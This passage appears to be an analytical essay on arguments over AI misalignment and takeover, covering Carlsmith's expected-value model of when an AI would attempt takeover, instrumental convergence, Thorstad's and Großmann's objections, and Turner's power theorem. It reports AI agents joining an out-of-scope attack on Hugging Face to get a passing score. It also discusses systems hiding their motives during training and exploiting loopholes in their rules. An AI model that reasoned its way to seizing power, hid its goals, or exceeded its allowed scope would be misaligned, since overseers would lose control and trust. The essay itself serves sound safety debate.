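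Carlsmith distinguishes motives about outcomes from motives about actions. An agent that wants as few lies as possible in the world might tell one lie now to prevent five later, while an agent that refuses to lie would not, even if it expected to tell five lies later as a result. He would like AI systems to treat instructions in the second way, by asking whether an action follows their instructions rather than trying to maximize how often they follow instructions over time. Such a system would accept an order to shut down, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards.

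To be safe, an AI system would not need concepts that match human ones in every case. Image recognition programs make mistakes on specially altered pictures that would not fool a person, but they can still be reliable enough for everyday use. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks an AI system with an unusual idea of obedience could be safe if it refused to seize power in the situations it actually faced.

He also points out that, on the classic argument for AI takeover, even a system with exactly the right long-term values would take over the world, because power would help it bring about good outcomes. Having the right values would affect only what happened after the takeover. So in that argument, humans lose control because the system cares about long-term outcomes and can gain power easily, not because of a difference in goals, large or small.

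### Whether one ambitious motive is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it would always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that a system with strange motives might have only a few. For instance, it might care only about some odd version of reward. More importantly, he argues that an AI could want something a takeover would provide and still not choose to attempt one.

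He considers four things that affect the choice: how much the system wants the power, how averse it is to the actions needed to get it, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how satisfied it is with its best alternative. Suppose a system gives its normal work a value of 0, a successful takeover 20, and a failed attempt −100. It also dislikes the necessary deception, which costs it 8 points whether or not the attempt succeeds. If p is the chance of success, the expected value of trying is

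> 20p − 100(1 − p) − 8 = 120p − 108.

The system should try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent. If it finds a route that involves nothing it considers deceptive, the 8-point penalty disappears and the threshold falls to about 83 percent. If success is certain and it has no objection to the route, any desire for power, however weak, is enough reason to try.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that an AI system's attempt to take over would almost certainly succeed. If a system can take over by many routes, its dislike of a few won't reliably stop it, because it can choose another. But he rejects the assumption for systems of intermediate ability, which developers might use to make later systems safer. Developers can restrict what these systems can do as well as shape their motivations.

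Yudkowsky has also argued that powerful agents will pursue one consistent set of outcomes, because other agents could exploit them if they didn't. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink. Carlsmith replies that an agent which refuses to lie need not have circular preferences at any given moment. Even if refusing sometimes put it at a disadvantage, the disadvantage might be too small to matter in practice.

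His optimism has limits. Companies will want AI systems that pursue some results over years, and refusing to break rules will get in the way. A system may then look for actions its rules do not quite forbid. He also worries that a system could behave well in training to hide its real motives. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than humans, with alien drives, to turn down opportunities for power. He wrote that he was about to join the AI company Anthropic but was speaking only for himself.

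The attack on Hugging Face, eight months after his essay, supports both his account of current motives and his worries. The agents seem to have wanted a passing score, which is a recognisable goal and not an especially alien one. But many of them joined an attack they knew was out of scope, and his approach relies on them to refuse that kind of action.

Carlsmith can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI motives will not be exactly right. They mainly disagree about whether AI systems will pursue long-term outcomes so hard, and gain power so easily, that small errors in those motives become disastrous.

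### A definition that includes power

Carlsmith avoids the switch differently in his 2021 report, though a reader of its short summary could easily interpret "misaligned" weakly in the premise about difficulty and much more strongly in the premise about power.

The full premise about difficulty leaves less room for this. The premise is that it will be much harder to build systems that do *not* seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, on the inputs they would encounter if deployed. The next premise is that some deployed systems will seek power with serious effects, such as more than a trillion dollars in total damage. The definition therefore already includes the danger, and an assistant that misquotes dates does not meet it.

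This makes the premise about difficulty harder to support, since evidence of ordinary faults no longer counts. Carlsmith's report tries to connect faulty objectives with power-seeking through a hypothesis called *instrumental convergence*, which he applies to systems that plan and understand how power would help them. If such a system plans in pursuit of faulty objectives in some situation, he expects that it would generally also seek power in some situation, because power is useful for almost any objective.

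He presents this as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, training might produce a planning version of the grid system that still neglects town B but never considers a plan to gain power. He thinks this would be hard to achieve because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful it could recognise.

Another objection is that most people do not seem to pursue much power. He answers that whether they do depends on how much they would have to give up to get it. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

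An argument could also switch between two readings of the word "some". The hypothesis implies only that a system with faulty objectives would seek power on some physically possible input, but the argument for catastrophe requires it to do so on an input it will actually receive. Carlsmith distinguishes these claims, as he does full and practical alignment, and argues separately that it will be difficult to ensure good behaviour on the inputs systems actually receive.

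He also warns that people may confuse weaker and stronger ideas of planning and strategic awareness at different points in their reasoning, and he thinks this is one of the most likely ways the argument could mislead them. He never claims that disaster follows automatically, and in April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

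### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad challenges the step from misalignment to catastrophe. He reconstructs an "argument from misalignment" with two premises. The first is that people will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned AI agents. The second is that such agents would probably pursue certain things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. The conclusion is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue such things to that degree.

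The premise about deployment is unsurprising if a slight overvaluation of green tea counts as misalignment, but then it doesn't support the premise about disempowerment. Thorstad says the disempowerment premise requires misalignment to mean something as strong as catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping. He accepts that training may produce some unintended goals and that developers may fail to notice them. But he concludes that nobody has given good reason to expect such a dramatic divergence, and that the argument therefore does not succeed.

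Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that power would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they would pursue it. Discussions of instrumental convergence often combine the two. More money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A defender therefore has to show both that AI agents would want power and that they would not care enough about the harm to hold back.

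Thorstad's most direct evidence about AI models, such as the refusal to infect people with tumours, comes from conversations with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which he calls far from the best model available. Its answers count against the idea that an advanced system would have to interpret every instruction crudely. But the Hugging Face agents show that a system can understand a limit and still ignore it.

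One reply open to defenders is to accept that most differences will be slight and argue for the fragility premise. Supporters of fragility deny Thorstad's assumption that slight misalignment is too weak to support the premise about disempowerment, and he does not argue against them at this point. To answer him, though, they still have to show why a small preference for tea would become disastrous.

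They can also deny that they need a "wide range" of dangerous agents. Carlsmith's premise is that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, and one might be enough if it were far more powerful than everyone else. Finally, they can use the full version of Carlsmith's premise about difficulty, which specifies power-seeking. Thorstad takes his wording from the short version, which uses only the words "aligned" and "misaligned", so his objection that slight misalignment is too weak has less force against the full version. His demand for evidence that systems would seek *catastrophic* power applies to both.

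Thorstad finds a similar gap in a mathematical argument about power by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define power as, roughly, an agent's ability to achieve a range of possible goals. They prove that, under certain conditions, actions that keep more options open are best under at least as many ways of assigning rewards as actions that close options off are. A system that shuts down has only one option left, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on.

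Power in this sense includes being in a good position to help people or save whales. Disempowering humanity is a different matter, and using the word "power" for both does not show that one leads to the other. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, but this is not part of their theorem.

Thorstad also questions how much counting rewards can show. He imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large set of states in which an agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. If a sensible agent would treat counting sheep forever as much the same as shutting down, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

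An argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne has a different gap. They expect companies to build AI workers that pursue long-term goals and promote some people's welfare over others', which would bring them into conflict with humans. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that the same is true of countries. Most invest for the long term, favour their own citizens, and sometimes come into conflict with foreigners. This alone is not a good reason to think that countries will destroy humanity. Anyone who fears they will has to explain how, for example by discussing nuclear weapons and the people who control them.

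The AI workers in this example may not be misaligned with their designers. If a company builds a system to win contracts from its rivals and the system does so, the conflict is between the company and its rivals. Whether such conflicts become destructive is a separate question from whether the system has acquired a goal its designer did not intend.

### When sceptics switch

People also use the trivial reading to dismiss concern about AI:

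> All intelligent systems are misaligned.
> People have lived with such systems for thousands of years.
> So misaligned AI is nothing to worry about.

If "misaligned" means "falls short in some respect", it is true that all intelligent systems are misaligned and that people have long lived with misaligned systems. But the conclusion then covers only shortfalls like those people have already survived, not a powerful system with a goal that seriously conflicts with theirs. If "misaligned" means "has a seriously harmful goal of its own", it is false that all intelligent systems are misaligned, and the long record of living with ordinary managers and governments is no longer relevant.

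A sceptic can repair the argument by showing that AI systems will be misaligned in familiar ways and will have no more power than existing institutions. That would be a serious case for reassurance, but it would rest on evidence about AI systems, and the fact that everything is misaligned would add almost nothing to it.

Another sceptical argument is that perfect alignment is impossible because human values conflict and change. On this view, trying to "solve" alignment is a category mistake, because people have to keep maintaining it, as they do good relations between countries. This is a good objection to promises to align an AI system with everyone's values for ever. But *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* defines the alignment problem so that solving it does not require a system people would trust to rule the universe. If "solved" means that systems follow instructions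 without seizing power, the problem may still be soluble even though no system can please everyone.

A task that needs continuous maintenance can also include particular problems that can be solved. A hospital never finishes preventing infections, because new patients and new bacteria keep arriving. But its staff can still work out how to sterilise a scalpel, and they should do so even though nobody can keep the building perfectly clean.

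Großmann's claim that alignment is not solvable is more careful. He means that nobody can give a general guarantee that a complex AI system will meet its target in every situation it may encounter in open-ended use. Some of his evidence comes from computer science. Certain properties of sufficiently expressive programs are *undecidable*, which means that no single procedure can correctly determine whether each such program has them. He cites similar results about checking whether a system is aligned and predicting whether an action will cause harm.

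As Großmann notes, these results concern the worst case. He does not conclude that every system is hard to verify, and he accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A general verification procedure may be impossible even though programmers can prove that a particular sorting program works. The lack of a guarantee also does not mean that a system will fail. Engineers can estimate how much weight a bridge will bear even though no one can guarantee that it will never collapse.

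Großmann does not equivocate, because he explains what he means by "solvable". But someone who knows only his title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, could easily take it to mean that developers cannot make AI systems much safer. His arguments do not establish that, and he says that alignment remains an important way to control risk.

Großmann considers the objection that approximate alignment may be good enough. He agrees that many uses do not require perfect behaviour, but his point that rare failures add up still applies. He adds that a failure may spread when systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that behave worse but perform better.

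If failures can spread, one bad copy could do far more damage than its original error rate suggests, which makes this possibility more worrying than the number of failures alone. But the argument then assumes something about how systems copy themselves and compete, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Without that evidence, the lack of a perfect guarantee supports neither alarm nor the view that alignment research is futile.

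### Why a bad argument can have a true conclusion

If an argument switches between two meanings of a word, it fails, but its conclusion may still be true. Suppose someone argues that a medicine must be dangerous because every medicine has side effects. The argument is bad, but the medicine may still be dangerous, and we can find out only from trials or patients' records.

Thorstad and Svarc mostly observe this limit. Thorstad argues that leading arguments fail to establish catastrophic power-seeking, but he doesn't claim to have proved that it will never happen. Svarc says it may still be reasonable to fear that nation-states will destroy humanity. His reply shows only that a conflict between their goals and some people's is not enough to justify that fear.

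The same is true of the substantive reading. Researchers learned that CoinRun agents run past the coin by observing them, not from a definition of misalignment, and they would have the same evidence if nobody had claimed that all intelligent systems are misaligned.
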